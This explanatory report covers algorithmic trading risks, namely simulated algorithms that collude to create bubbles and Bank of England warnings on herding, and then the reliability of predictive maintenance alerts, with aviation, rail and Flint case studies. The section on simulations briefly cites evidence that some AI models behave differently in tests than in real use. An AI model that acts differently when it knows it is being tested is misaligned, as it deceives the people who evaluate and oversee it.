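*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a second paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, gave the algorithms some ability to plan ahead. The simulated market now included trend-followers, who buy because a price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who bet against wrong prices with limited money.

The planning algorithms learned to buy together after good news, which pushed the price above the asset's value and attracted the trend-followers. The planning algorithms then sold at the inflated price. According to Goldstein, the coordinated buying creates a bubble and the coordinated selling creates a "crash-like reversal". If people traded this way, regulators would call it market manipulation if they could prove a plan. Another firm's trend-following model could start losing money despite a good record, because new algorithms had learned to exploit it.

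### Do the simulations apply to real markets?

Goldstein considers the results quite credible as a guide to real markets because people may behave differently in a laboratory, but these algorithms cannot detect that they are in one. This is a fair point about algorithms that use a table of Q values, but it is less convincing for language models, since Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

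The simulated market may also differ from a real one in important ways. Its algorithms can practise repeatedly at no cost, under fixed rules, against a small group of similar rivals. A real firm pays for every failed experiment, its rivals replace their models, and people with other sources of information trade alongside the algorithms. Goldstein expects people to remain in the market for that reason and is studying how they interact with algorithms.

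Nobody can yet check the results against actual trading, because there are no data on which firms use which algorithms. The simulations therefore show that collusion without communication is possible, but not whether it happens in real markets or how common it is.

### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England is more concerned about AI systems that all react in the same way than about collusion. Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee and a former trader, made the argument early in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), warning of an "increasingly brittle and highly correlated financial market". Once firms agree on which type of model works best, they have little financial reason to pay for a different one. Hall compared this with the 1990s, when banks and funds copied the methods of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among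 its founders that nearly collapsed in 1998. He called his prediction an intuition and allowed that AI traders might turn out to be as varied as people.

In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall named herding as a possible future risk. The committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denied. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations that would focus on herding.

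In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they respond similarly to the same triggers. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, said that if AI systems start to outperform older models in tests, firms may rely on them more directly for trading, which could "increase the risk of correlated behaviour". The Bank asks whether regulators have "the visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms" to contain this risk.

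Hall returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a speech the Bank of England published on 11 November 2026. The next day, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's view that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, meaning the willingness of others to trade without a large change in price.

These warnings are about what agents could do if firms gave them more control, so they are consistent with Hall's 2025 statement. The July report found that trading firms mainly used the more autonomous systems for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work. In November, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important financial functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee also noted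 that harm could arise even if each system did what its owner intended.

### Do language models herd?

Some experiments suggest that language models are less prone to herding than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory studies in which each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. People sometimes ignore their own hint and follow the crowd. The language models relied more on the hint, so they might produce fewer bubbles caused by herding. But when the researchers told them to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd if that was the profitable choice.

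The result is reassuring about imitation, but firms' models can act alike without imitating each other, as in the example of the four funds, which never looked at each other's trades. Traders in the laboratory receive separate hints, whereas agents at several firms may run on the same language model and read the same news. In one experiment described by Ren and colleagues, 69% of fake news items reached a trading agent's decision and 26.7% changed its trade. If many firms used similar agents, one false story could lead them all to sell within the same few minutes.

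The Bank is studying this with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank in Project Logos, in which language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. They want to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. A firm could change those features in its own agents, but it would not know what its competitors had chosen.

### Market-wide stops

A firm's kill switch withdraws only that firm's orders. Breeden raised the possibility of controls that would "limit or stop trading market-wide" when malfunctioning AI triggers a price collapse, but as a question for the Bank's research, not as a proposed rule.

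Exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, whatever the cause. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the Flash Crash did not reach. The five-second pause in E-mini trading during the crash is the best argument for such controls, because prices began to recover immediately afterwards.

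A badly designed trading halt can make a market fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced a system that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The system closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within about half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the system. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them.

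A trading halt aimed at faulty AI would also require someone to decide quickly that the models were at fault. Hall warned in 2024 that if a neural network suddenly switched from buying to selling, a person would find it extremely difficult to tell whether it had made an error or responded to real information in the pattern of prices. A circuit breaker based only on price doesn't require that judgement, but it interrupts falls that bad news fully justifies.

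## How do algorithms decide when equipment is serviced?

An airline that learns on Monday that a valve may be failing can often wait until Thursday night to replace it, so people have time to question whether it needs replacing. But by the time the job reaches a mechanic, several programs have turned sensor readings into an instruction with a date, and the mechanic can't tell from the date how uncertain the original failure estimate was.

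### Three approaches to maintenance

A company can repair equipment after it fails, service it at fixed intervals, or service it when data suggest that it is about to fail, which is called predictive maintenance. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses the example of a tyre. The armed forces can drive on it until it bursts, which may damage the suspension and injure people. They can replace it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Or they can use sensor readings and records of earlier tyres to estimate the best time to replace it. One vehicle may need all three approaches, because some parts are cheap to replace and harmless when they fail, so they can be left until they do.

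The simplest fixed schedule, block replacement, replaces all parts of one type on the same day. It is easy to run because a manager only has to choose the interval, but it throws away parts that are nearly new. In *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026), a policy that accounted for every part's age beat the best block schedule by as much as 50%, although nobody could compute such a policy for a large fleet.

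### The cheapest replacement age

A common compromise is to replace each part at a set age, or when it fails if that happens sooner. Suppose an airline has 100 aircraft with two engines each, and every engine has a valve that controls the temperature of the hot air the engine supplies to the cabin. Replacing a valve at a planned stop costs €10,000, while a failure in service costs €200,000, including delays and cancelled flights.

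If the airline replaces valves at age T, its average cost per valve per year is:

[planned cost × R(T) + failure cost × (1 − R(T))] ÷ ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt

R(T) is the probability that a valve survives to age T. The numerator is the expected cost of replacing one valve, and the integral is the average time a valve spends in service. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (2026) traces the formula to work published in 1955. A single replacement age is cheapest if the failure rate keeps rising without limit as the part ages, according to *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026). If the failure rate is constant, an old valve is no more likely to fail next week than a new one, and replacing it early wastes money.

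Suppose the valves last ten years on average and their failure rate rises slowly with age (a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 1.5):

| Replacement age | Valves that fail first | Average cost per valve per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | €15,200 |
| 2.5 years | 10% | €12,200 |
| 5 years | 26% | €13,400 |
| 10 years | 58% | €16,300 |
| Only after failure | 100% | €20,000 |

Replacing the valves at about two and a half years costs the airline the least. But nine out of ten valves still work at that age, and half of all valves would last more than eight years. The airline could avoid much of this waste if it could tell which valves were wearing out.

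### From a sensor to a work order

*Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, by Sindewald, Latini and Rice of Boeing, describes how the company did this for a similar valve on the 737 MAX. Seals in the mechanism that moves the valve had begun to tear, and warnings about it had become a leading cause of schedule disruptions across the worldwide fleet.

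Sensors measure the air's pressure and temperature and the valve's position, and a recorder typically stores one reading a second. After the flight, the aircraft transmits the readings. A program then removes impossible values, marks gaps and selects comparable parts of each flight, since a healthy valve behaves differently in a climb than in level cruise. If the program treats missing readings as normal, it will score a valve as healthy without any evidence.

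The next program reduces the readings to a health score. It might compare the measured temperature with what a physics-based model predicts for a healthy valve, and find that the air has been 12°C too hot on five flights in a row. Boeing used a model-based method for its alerts on the 737 MAX valve, but cautions that a model developed for stable cruise may not capture what happens when conditions change.

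A forecasting model uses the score to estimate the probability of failure or the remaining useful life, which is the time or use left before a component fails. If 15 of 100 earlier valves with similar scores failed within a week, the estimated probability of failure within a week is 15%. Koutas and Straub (2025), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, express remaining useful life as a range of possible values with probabilities attached, because sensors are noisy and the part's future workload is unknown.

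If the forecast crosses the threshold, the airline receives an alert. An engineer who accepts it creates a work order, and a scheduling program finds a date, a crew and a replacement valve. The first version of Boeing's alert usually arrived a day or two after the flight, because the files were large and took time to process. Boeing later moved the calculation onto the aircraft, which made real-time alerts possible.

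### Where a person can refuse

The engineer can reject the alert or let it expire. A planner can postpone the work order, and a mechanic who finds nothing wrong may leave the valve in place. Their freedom to refuse depends on the alert's purpose. The consultant Leonard Beauchemin told NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, that a part can fall short of an airline's own reliability standard while remaining within the manufacturer's limits for safe flight. The airline may choose to keep using such a part, but it can't fly with one that is unairworthy.

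When there is no alert, as with the water company's pump, nobody gets the chance to refuse. This matters more when alerts replace routine checks. Boeing has obtained regulatory approval for such a system on the 787, starting with tyre pressure, brake wear and fuel filters. Mechanics used to check these at set times. Under the new system, they act when the data indicate a need, so the airline also depends on the system to monitor whether the data are arriving properly.

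### When an alert is worth acting on

The simplest alert rule is to service a part when the probability of failure before the next check, multiplied by the cost of failure, exceeds the cost of service. The water company's 5% threshold followed this rule. The threshold for the airline's valves is also 5%, because service costs €10,000 and a failure costs €200,000.

Suppose the airline checks each of its 200 valves 50 times a year, which makes 10,000 checks. In 20 of them, the valve has a developing fault that will make it fail before the next check. The system catches 90% of these faults and raises false alarms on 1% of healthy valves:

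| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Developing fault | 18 | 2 |
| Healthy valve | About 100 | About 9,880 |

Only 18 of about 118 alerts, or 15%, are right, but acting on them is still worthwhile because 15% is three times the threshold. Acting on one alert costs €10,000 and avoids an expected loss of about €30,600. A manager who sees mechanics replace healthy valves six times out of seven may wrongly conclude that the system is useless and tell them to ignore it.

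Acting on every alert costs about €1.18 million over the year, and the two missed faults cost another €400,000. The total of €1.58 million, or about €7,900 per valve, is far below the €4 million that 20 failures would cost. Replacing valves at the best fixed age would cost €12,200 per valve, though to use alerts the airline must also pay for the sensors and software.

Most alerts are false because faults are rare. With 9,980 healthy valves, a 1% error rate produces about 100 false alarms. Acting on the alerts would still be worthwhile as long as the false-alarm rate stayed below about 3.4%.

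A higher threshold would make a larger share of the alerts correct but cost the airline more overall. Suppose it cut false alarms to 0.1% of healthy valves but caught only 60% of faults. The system would give 12 true alerts and about 10 false ones. But the eight missed faults would cost €1.6 million, and the airline's total cost would rise by about €240,000.

### What the simple rule assumes

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 5% of the valves given a 5% risk go on to fail. It also assumes that servicing always prevents the failure and never introduces a new fault, and that the airline knows both costs and cares only about the average cost. If a failure could injure people, safety limits apply regardless of the cost calculation.

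Koutas and Straub call the simple threshold a standard strategy but warn that it can perform poorly. It treats the €10,000 as money that the airline saves for good by waiting. If the service consists of replacing the valve, waiting a week only postpones the expense. They therefore compare replacing a part now with replacing it at the next opportunity. Leaving out a small term, their rule is to replace it now if:

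probability of failure × (failure cost − planned cost) > average cost of keeping a part in service until the next opportunity

At the best fixed age, a valve costs €12,200 a year, or €244 for each of the 50 periods between checks. Dividing €244 by €190,000 gives a threshold of about 0.13%, far below 5%. The 5% threshold suits an inspection or adjustment that does not extend the valve's life, while the lower one suits a replacement. Both lead to the same decisions in this example, because a valve with an alert has a 15% risk and one without has a risk of about 0.02%. The decisions would differ for a valve with a 1% risk, which is above the lower threshold but below 5%.

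Some operators wait much longer. Suresh Narayanan, chief executive of the maintenance company Jets MRO, told NBAA that action typically starts when a model gives a 70–80% probability of failure within a defined period, when readings approach the manufacturer's limits, or when several related measurements worsen together. By the simple rule, a 75% threshold makes sense only if a failure costs a third more than a planned service. But if the period is long and the operator can check again next week, the probability of failure before that check is lower, so waiting has a lower expected cost.

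### How a firm date hides an uncertain estimate

A scheduling program has to fit many jobs to a limited number of crews, parts and hangar spaces. The programs described in *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020), a research review, search for the schedule with the lowest total cost within limits such as the available labour and the places a crew can visit.

The program may need to order parts before anyone decides to use them. Koutas and Straub give a similar threshold for ordering a spare. The program should order one when the probability that the installed part will fail before a replacement could arrive exceeds the daily cost of storing a spare divided by the daily cost of lacking one. If storage costs €50 a day and a grounded aircraft costs €5,000 a day, the threshold is 1%.

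Suppose the scheduler books one of the flagged valves for Thursday night. The planner's screen shows the aircraft, the task, two technicians and four hours of work. There is an 85% chance that the valve is healthy, but the screen may present the job in the same way as one for a tyre that has reached its legal limit.

A planner who cannot see the probability of failure may be too relaxed or too strict about the date. If the risk is spread evenly over the week, each day's delay adds about €4,400 to the expected cost of failure. Postponing the job three days to make room for another therefore adds about €13,000 to that expected cost, more than the price of the service itself. But if the planner cancels a flight to keep the Thursday date, at a cost of €30,000, the airline spends €40,000, including the service, to avoid an expected loss of €30,600.

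The threshold should also change with the schedule. *Branching out* (2026) separates the fixed cost of a maintenance visit from the cost of working on each component. If €4,000 of the €10,000 pays for bringing the aircraft in and opening it up, replacing the valve during an already planned visit costs €6,000, and the simple threshold falls to 3%.

A single figure for remaining useful life can mislead a planner even more. Koutas and Straub tested their rules on simulated forecasts with large errors. With errors of that size, a part with a median estimate of 60 flights has a 95% chance of failing between about 27 and 131 flights. Suppose an aircraft makes four flights a day and the scheduler books a replacement after 56 flights, on the last free night before the estimated failure. The part has about a 43% chance of failing before then. Booking the replacement after 28 flights would cut the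 risk to about 3%.

Large prediction errors do not always lead to bad maintenance decisions. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) tested a model on a standard set of simulated jet engines. The model overestimated the remaining life of 35% of the engines, in one case by 50 flights. A rule that sent engines for maintenance when their estimated remaining life was 30 flights or fewer still missed only one engine that needed it and raised three false alarms. For uncertain estimates near the threshold, the study recommends further diagnostic tests before deciding.

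Limited failure records also make the best replacement time uncertain. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models*, studied the air-conditioning failures of a single aircraft. For the ninth period between failures, the 95% confidence interval for the recommended replacement time ran from less than a sixth of that time to more than three times as long. Waiting until the upper end of the interval raised the estimated cost by only 8%, but it raised the chance of failure before replacement from 9% to 33%.

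The same thing happens with the airline's valves. Replacing them at five years instead of two and a half raises the average cost by about 10%, but the share that fail before being replaced rises from 10% to 26%. A program that minimises average cost will treat the two ages as almost equally good, though a manager who has to explain the failures to passengers may prefer the earlier one.

Wu and colleagues recommend giving planners a range of replacement times instead of a single one. In *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty*, Baranowski and Bauer (2026) propose testing whole schedules against many simulated futures and comparing their worst outcomes as well as their average costs. Their proposal is theoretical, but an airline could begin by displaying the probability of failure and the cost of a day's delay beside each job.

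### Current use by airlines

Airlines have started to automate scheduling as well as forecasting. Aer Lingus is introducing AISmartPlan, which combines flight schedules, aircraft availability and staffing limits, and matches technicians to aircraft. Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* reports that planners can change its plans by dragging jobs on a screen. In an announcement by the airline's parent company, IAG (2026), an Aer Lingus planning manager said that work that used to take hours each day now takes minutes, "with far greater confidence in the outcome". That confidence may be justified, but planners who no longer build the schedule by hand have fewer occasions to ask why a job is on it.

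IAG also developed a tool in 2025 that compares millions of scenarios to suggest a maintenance programme for each engine. Delta's maintenance division has monitored engines since 2002 and whole aircraft since 2015, according to a presentation by its predictive technology manager, Ames (2025). It now develops forecasts in an alliance with Airbus and several equipment makers.

Maintenance firms are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk, according to Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems*. One approach is to wait for more evidence. Joe Peebles of JP Aerotechnics, which repairs business aircraft, told NBAA that his team looks for trends that persist, get worse and affect systems an aircraft needs for departure. He recommends acting sooner if the aircraft is heading somewhere remote. This fits the cost rule, under which the airline's threshold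 would fall from 5% to 2.5% if a failure there cost €400,000.

The airline could instead inspect each valve before replacing it. If an inspection cost €1,000 and was always correct, the airline would spend about €298,000 a year on its 118 alerts instead of €1.18 million. However, an inspector may be unable to detect a fault at an early stage, a problem that an airline specialist raised in Air International (2023). A result of "no fault found" therefore does not prove that the alert was false. If inspections missed more than about a quarter of the real faults, replacing every valve without inspection would be cheaper.

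Boeing manages thousands of alerts from development to retirement. Sindewald and colleagues recommend setting a minimum performance, based on costs, before developing an alert, and testing the alert on live data before releasing it to the whole fleet. Airlines then have a "burn-in" period to get used to it. After that, Boeing can look for alerts that airlines often reject or let expire, and examine the worst in detail. It must first rule out other explanations, such as missing data or a spare parts shortage. Sindewald and colleagues want poor alerts retired because they cause fatigue and distrust. Alerts also become obsolete when the equipment changes. After the supplier of the 737 MAX valve introduced a modification that greatly reduced failures, Boeing began suppressing the old alerts for airlines that had reported fitting it.

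Acceptance rates are easy to collect, but they don't measure whether alerts are right. Engineers might reject the valve alerts in the example because 85% are false, even though acting on them saves money. They might also accept a worthless alert out of habit. Boeing says it also checks whether acting on an alert resolved the problem. That is better evidence, but it doesn't cover faults that raised no alert.

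### Current use in factories

Manufacturers use condition data for similar reasons. *Manufacturers are using condition data to plan repairs before breakdowns* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the main potential gain as time to schedule repairs, order parts and stop a disruption from spreading along a production line.

Augury, which sells machine monitoring, reports that many factory maintenance teams have quietly stopped acting on most of their alerts after too many false ones. In its example, a system generates 500 alerts for a team that can handle 50 a week. Augury blames inaccurate alerts more than their number, an explanation that also helps it sell its own system as more accurate.

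A team in that position cannot follow the simple cost rule, even if all 500 alerts are above the threshold, because each job it takes on displaces another. If the jobs take equally long, the team should start with those that save the most after subtracting the cost of the work. If two machines cost the same to service, one with a 10% risk of a €300,000 failure should come before one with an 80% risk of a €20,000 failure. Sorting only by probability of failure would reverse that order.

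## How would a manager find out that a maintenance model is wrong?

If mechanics replace a valve because a model predicts it will fail, the valve can no longer fail in service. The airline's failure records therefore look the same whether the prediction was right or wrong. To find out how good the model is, a manager needs evidence that ordinary maintenance does not produce.

### The missing comparison

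In the earlier example, an airline's model raised about 118 alerts in a year, catching 18 real faults and missing two. Those figures were assumptions, but a real manager would see only 118 replacements and two failures.

Mechanics replaced the valve after each of the 118 alerts, before it could fail, so the manager can't tell how many alerts were right. The count is zero if an alert is right only when the valve fails, and 118 if every replacement counts as a prevented failure. The manager also can't work out the miss rate, the share of real faults that raise no alert. The true rate is 10%, or 2 faults out of 20, but the manager doesn't know how many faults the model caught. As far as the manager can tell, the rate could be anywhere from less than 2% (2 out of 120), if every alert was right, to 100% (2 out of 2), if every alert was false.

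Comparing the results with earlier years helps a little. A drop from 20 failures a year to two suggests that the model works, but the supplier may also have improved the valve, as happened with Boeing's valve on the 737 MAX, or the airline may have flown less. Companies also tend to introduce a model after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better even without the model.

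### Reported successes in the US military

GAO encountered this problem in its 2022 review of predictive maintenance in the US armed forces. The Army reported avoiding four serious aircraft accidents, and saving $215 million on Black Hawk helicopters over six years. The Navy and Marine Corps estimated that replacing faulty helicopter parts early had prevented 29 emergency landings. The Marine Corps reported 32% less downtime for its amphibious assault vehicles.

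Physical evidence supports some of these successes, such as the cracked and contaminated bearings that mechanics found in the Navy's helicopters. But the figure of 29 avoided landings is an estimate, and it depends on an assumption about which of the faulty parts would have failed in flight. Army aviation officials told GAO that they could give examples of success but lacked the metric or the historical data to show cause and effect. Air Force officials said they chose components partly by how much trouble they caused, and the worst parts in one year often do better the next even if nobody changes anything.

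GAO found that the services generally had no specific measures of whether predictive maintenance worked. The Navy was a partial exception, because in trials on a fighter jet and a class of destroyer it tracked how much maintenance was predictive and how much followed a breakdown. A fall in breakdown repairs is a good sign, but the share of maintenance that is predictive is a poor measure of accuracy, because needless replacements also raise it.

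The review made 16 recommendations. As of January 2026, GAO listed nine as implemented and seven as open. Six of the seven concern metrics or monitoring in the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force. The Navy had completed the recommendations addressed to it on both. The Army expected to develop its metrics in 2027, and the Air Force had set a June 2026 deadline for its monitoring procedures.

### Retraining on incomplete records

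Early replacement also distorts the data that engineers use to improve a model. Suppose the airline retrains its model every year on records of each valve's readings and whether the valve failed within a week. Before the airline used the model, about 15 in 100 valves with high readings failed. Now mechanics replace them all, so the records show that none failed. A model trained only on these records would predict no failures from high readings and stop raising alerts, so the failures would return.

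The airline could instead record every replaced valve as a failure, but the new model would then learn to repeat the old one's 100 false alarms. If the airline leaves the replaced valves out, the data will include only the two faults that the old model missed, and the new model will learn nothing about the other 18.

Statisticians have a standard method, called censoring, for parts that leave service before they fail. They record a valve removed after 400 days, for example, as having lasted at least 400 days. This works if the valve left service for an unrelated reason, such as the retirement of the aircraft. It gives misleading results if mechanics removed the valve because it seemed likely to fail, unless the analysis accounts for the readings that prompted the removal. Even then, if mechanics replace every valve with high readings, the airline has no record of what happens to one left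 in place. The airline should therefore keep its data from before it adopted the model and record why mechanics removed each part.

### How many faults are enough?

Even with perfect records, serious faults may be too rare to show that a model is safe. If a model misses a share p of faults, and the faults are independent, the chance that it catches all of n faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. When it has caught all n, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

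| Real faults, all of them caught | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the airline would need about 300 faults without a miss, which would take 15 years at 20 faults a year. One miss would raise that number to about 470. The model has missed two of 20 faults, which is consistent with any miss rate from about 1% to 32%.

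The airline's 10,000 checks a year do not solve this problem, because 9,980 of them involve healthy valves. A program that never raised an alert would be right in 99.8% of checks but miss every fault. A high share of correct alerts does not rule out missed faults either. GAO mentions an airline that claimed more than 95% of its predictive maintenance prompts were valid. That figure suggests few false alarms, but a model can achieve it by raising alerts only in the most obvious cases.

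A manufacturer can collect evidence faster by combining data from many customers. Fifteen similar airlines would have 300 faults in one year. But valves may fail differently in a hot, dusty climate, so a good combined record could hide a high miss rate at one airline.

### Inspecting removed parts

The cheapest new evidence usually comes from parts that mechanics have already removed. If a workshop opened and accurately tested the airline's 118 replaced valves, it would find developing faults in 18 and none in the other 100. The manager would then know that the model had caught 18 of 20 faults. At €1,000 per valve, the tests would add €118,000 to annual costs of about €1.58 million.

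However, a worn valve might not have failed within the week. The workshop can run the valve on a test rig to find out how long it lasts, but this costs more and may not reproduce flight conditions. Opening a part can also ruin it. Inspecting only removed parts cannot reveal a hidden fault in a part that the model classifies as healthy.

### Inspecting a random sample of healthy parts

Random inspections of valves that raised no alert could find hidden faults, but they would not be worthwhile for the airline in the example. Only two of about 9,880 checks without an alert involved a fault, so the airline would need about 4,900 inspections to find one. Those would cost €4.9 million, more than the €4 million that 20 failures would cost. The missed faults would also become apparent within a week without an inspection. Random inspections are more useful when faults are common or can stay hidden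 for a long time, as in a backup pump that runs only in emergencies.

The airline can reduce the cost by concentrating on doubtful cases. It could inspect half of the valves that score just below the alert threshold and 1% of the others. To estimate the total number of missed faults, it would count each fault found in the first group as two and each fault found in the second as 100. It must still choose the valves within each group at random, because if engineers pick the ones that look suspicious, the results will not represent the rest. The estimate will be rough, because each fault found in the 1% sample raises it by 100.

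Random inspection does not require leaving a suspect part in service, but a mechanic can damage a healthy valve by opening it. A more direct test would be to ignore some alerts at random and see which valves fail. In the example, each ignored alert would cost the airline about €20,000 more on average than replacing the valve. Ignoring 20 alerts would cost about €400,000 extra and lead to about three failures. A factory might accept such a test for a cheap fan that fails harmlessly, but nobody could justify it for a part that keeps a helicopter in the air.

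### Running a model silently

A company can also run a new model alongside its old maintenance schedule for a while, recording the model's forecasts without acting on them. The forecasts then have no effect on which parts fail, so the company can compare the two fairly.

The airline still cannot observe some outcomes under the old schedule. If it replaces valves at two and a half years, only about one in ten fails first, which gives roughly eight failures a year among 200 valves. Even if the silent model predicted all eight, its true miss rate could be as high as 31%. A year of silent running is therefore long enough to identify a very bad model but too short to confirm a very good one. The airline also has to pay for both systems during the trial.

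Safety is another limit, because if the silent model gives a strong warning about a critical part, engineers cannot ethically ignore it to protect the experiment. The company should decide beforehand which warnings will lead to an inspection, have someone read the warnings during the trial, and record what each inspection finds.

### The helicopter at West Franklin

On 28 December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92 helicopter lost control of its tail rotor while landing on the West Franklin gas platform in the North Sea. It spun through about 180 degrees and stopped near the edge of the deck. The two crew and nine passengers were unhurt, according to AIN's *UK S-92 Accident Investigators Recommend Real-time HUMS* (2018). The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) concluded that the helicopter would probably have crashed into the sea if the crew had lost control sooner, according to the BBC's *AAIB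 report released on S92 that spun out of control*.

A bearing in the tail rotor's controls had failed, and the helicopter's monitoring system had detected the problem the day before. The AAIB's *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018) gives the highest vibration reading from that earlier day as just over 17, when the alert limit was 1.75.

An engineer downloaded the data that evening. The main program showed no problems. A separate tool plotted the bearing's readings on a chart, but did not raise an alert when they exceeded the limit. The chart covered almost three months, so the last few hours took up very little of it. The engineer noticed an anomaly, but he and a colleague tried and failed to zoom in. The tool zoomed only when the user dragged the mouse right and down, while the main program also allowed dragging right and up. The operator's written procedure also omitted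 the review of these readings. The engineers released the helicopter for flight.

The operator's support team in Norway reviewed the same data the next morning and found the high readings. The team called Aberdeen at 13:11, more than four hours after the accident.

A manager who assessed only whether the monitoring system detected faults would have counted this as a success. To find the weakness, the manager would have had to test the whole process, for example by giving engineers old data with a known fault and seeing whether they found the fault.

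Since 2015, the operator had been trying out new software that automatically listed every reading above its limit on the first page. Engineers still used the old software when they released helicopters for flight, because the manufacturer had not yet updated the maintenance manual. A review aimed at reducing false alerts had raised the limit to 2.5 in the new software, but a reading of 17 was far above either limit.

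There was little time for even a perfect review. The first high reading came five operating hours before the accident, about four of them in the air. UK guidance allowed up to 25 flying hours between reviews of such readings, and this operator's own limit was five.

After the accident, operators inspected these bearings worldwide. By April 2017, among 253 helicopters, they had removed 19 shafts with their bearings. They removed ten of these shafts because of high vibration readings. The manufacturer examined all 19 and found unusual wear in only one. This suggests that most of the alerts were false or very early. But the inspections could not show how the other bearings would have fared if left in service, and investigators never established why the bearing in the accident failed.

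The AAIB recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require near-real-time analysis, with warnings to the crew at least before take-off and after landing. EASA declined, arguing that an in-flight warning could lead a pilot to make a dangerous emergency landing, and that monitoring systems were not reliable enough to justify this. A working group of EASA and helicopter manufacturers considered mandatory warnings "not justified and potentially counterproductive", according to the AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, a record of the responses updated in January 2026. The AAIB replied that it had deliberately left in-flight warnings out of its recommendation, and rated the response "Not Adequate".

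The AAIB's argument is convincing in this case. On the morning of the accident, nine of the 12 readings from the first leg were above the limit. The crew then landed on another platform, where a warning would have reached them before they took off for West Franklin.

### The East Palestine derailment

The monitoring system on the S-92 measured the fault correctly, but before the derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, the measurements were misleading. On 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train overheated until the axle broke. Thirty-eight cars derailed, and some of their hazardous chemicals caught fire.

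The train had passed three trackside detectors that measure bearing temperatures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, reported that the first reading was 38°F above the outside air temperature. The second, about 11 miles later near Salem, was 103°F above, and the third, some 19 miles further on, was 253°F above. The railway's rules required the crew to stop for an inspection at 170°F above the outside temperature, so only the third reading was high enough to require a stop, and it came too late to prevent the derailment.

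The bearing was in much worse condition at Salem than the 103°F reading suggested, and camera footage from the area showed fire beneath the train. These detectors measure heat from the outside of a bearing, which can be far cooler than the damaged parts inside. Someone who checked only whether the alarm followed its rules would have found nothing wrong, because the reading was below the threshold. To discover the error, the railway needed other evidence, such as the condition of bearings opened after moderate readings.

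Since July 2025, industry rules have required a railway to remove a car from service at a reading of 170°F, instead of 200°F, if the bearing is also hotter than others, according to the Association of American Railroads' *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine*. The association says comparing bearings avoids excessive false alarms, because healthy bearings can also get hot in sunny weather. But the lower threshold would not have caught the bearing at Salem.

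A rule based on how quickly the temperature rises might have done so, since the reading rose by 65°F in 11 miles. Trains' *FRA encourages railroads to make better use of hot bearing detector data* reported that the railways adopted an industry-wide rule of this kind in November 2025, after an analysis of 150 algorithms they were already using. Such an analysis needs reliable evidence of which bearings were really failing, but railways remove the hottest ones before they fail. The U.S. Congress' *Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, includes a section on defect detection systems.

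### Flint's lead pipes

In Flint, Michigan, crews could check a model's predictions by digging. The city switched to a new water source in 2014 without treating the water properly, and lead from old service lines, which connect homes to the water mains, contaminated the drinking water. The city had no reliable record of which homes had lead lines. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that used each home's age, value and location, along with water tests and the incomplete city records, to estimate the probability that the home had a lead line.

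The first excavations made lead lines look more common than they were. In 2016, crews found lead in the city-owned part of the line in 165 of 171 digs (96%), but officials had chosen homes that they expected to have lead, mostly in three neighbourhoods. Ten years later, crews had dug at all 31,930 addresses in the programme and found lead lines at about 41% of them, according to figures in Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026).

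Abernethy and colleagues recognised this bias and persuaded the city to use trucks that loosen soil with water and suck it up through a hose. An inspection cost as little as $250, while a full excavation that found only copper cost $2,500, so inspecting first paid for itself wherever the chance of finding copper was above 10%. They used some of the inspections to build a representative sample of homes, but the trucks could not dig through pavement, and 20% to 25% of attempts failed, so the sample may have under-represented homes with paved frontages.

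The model was right for about 92% of the 1,606 homes that the researchers had held back from its training, but those homes came from the same partly hand-picked set as the training homes. The researchers therefore repeated their cost analysis on a simulated city of homes that nobody had checked, and got nearly the same results. But they had to infer what pipes those homes had from homes where crews had already dug, so the simulation could not entirely rule out bias from the hand-picking.

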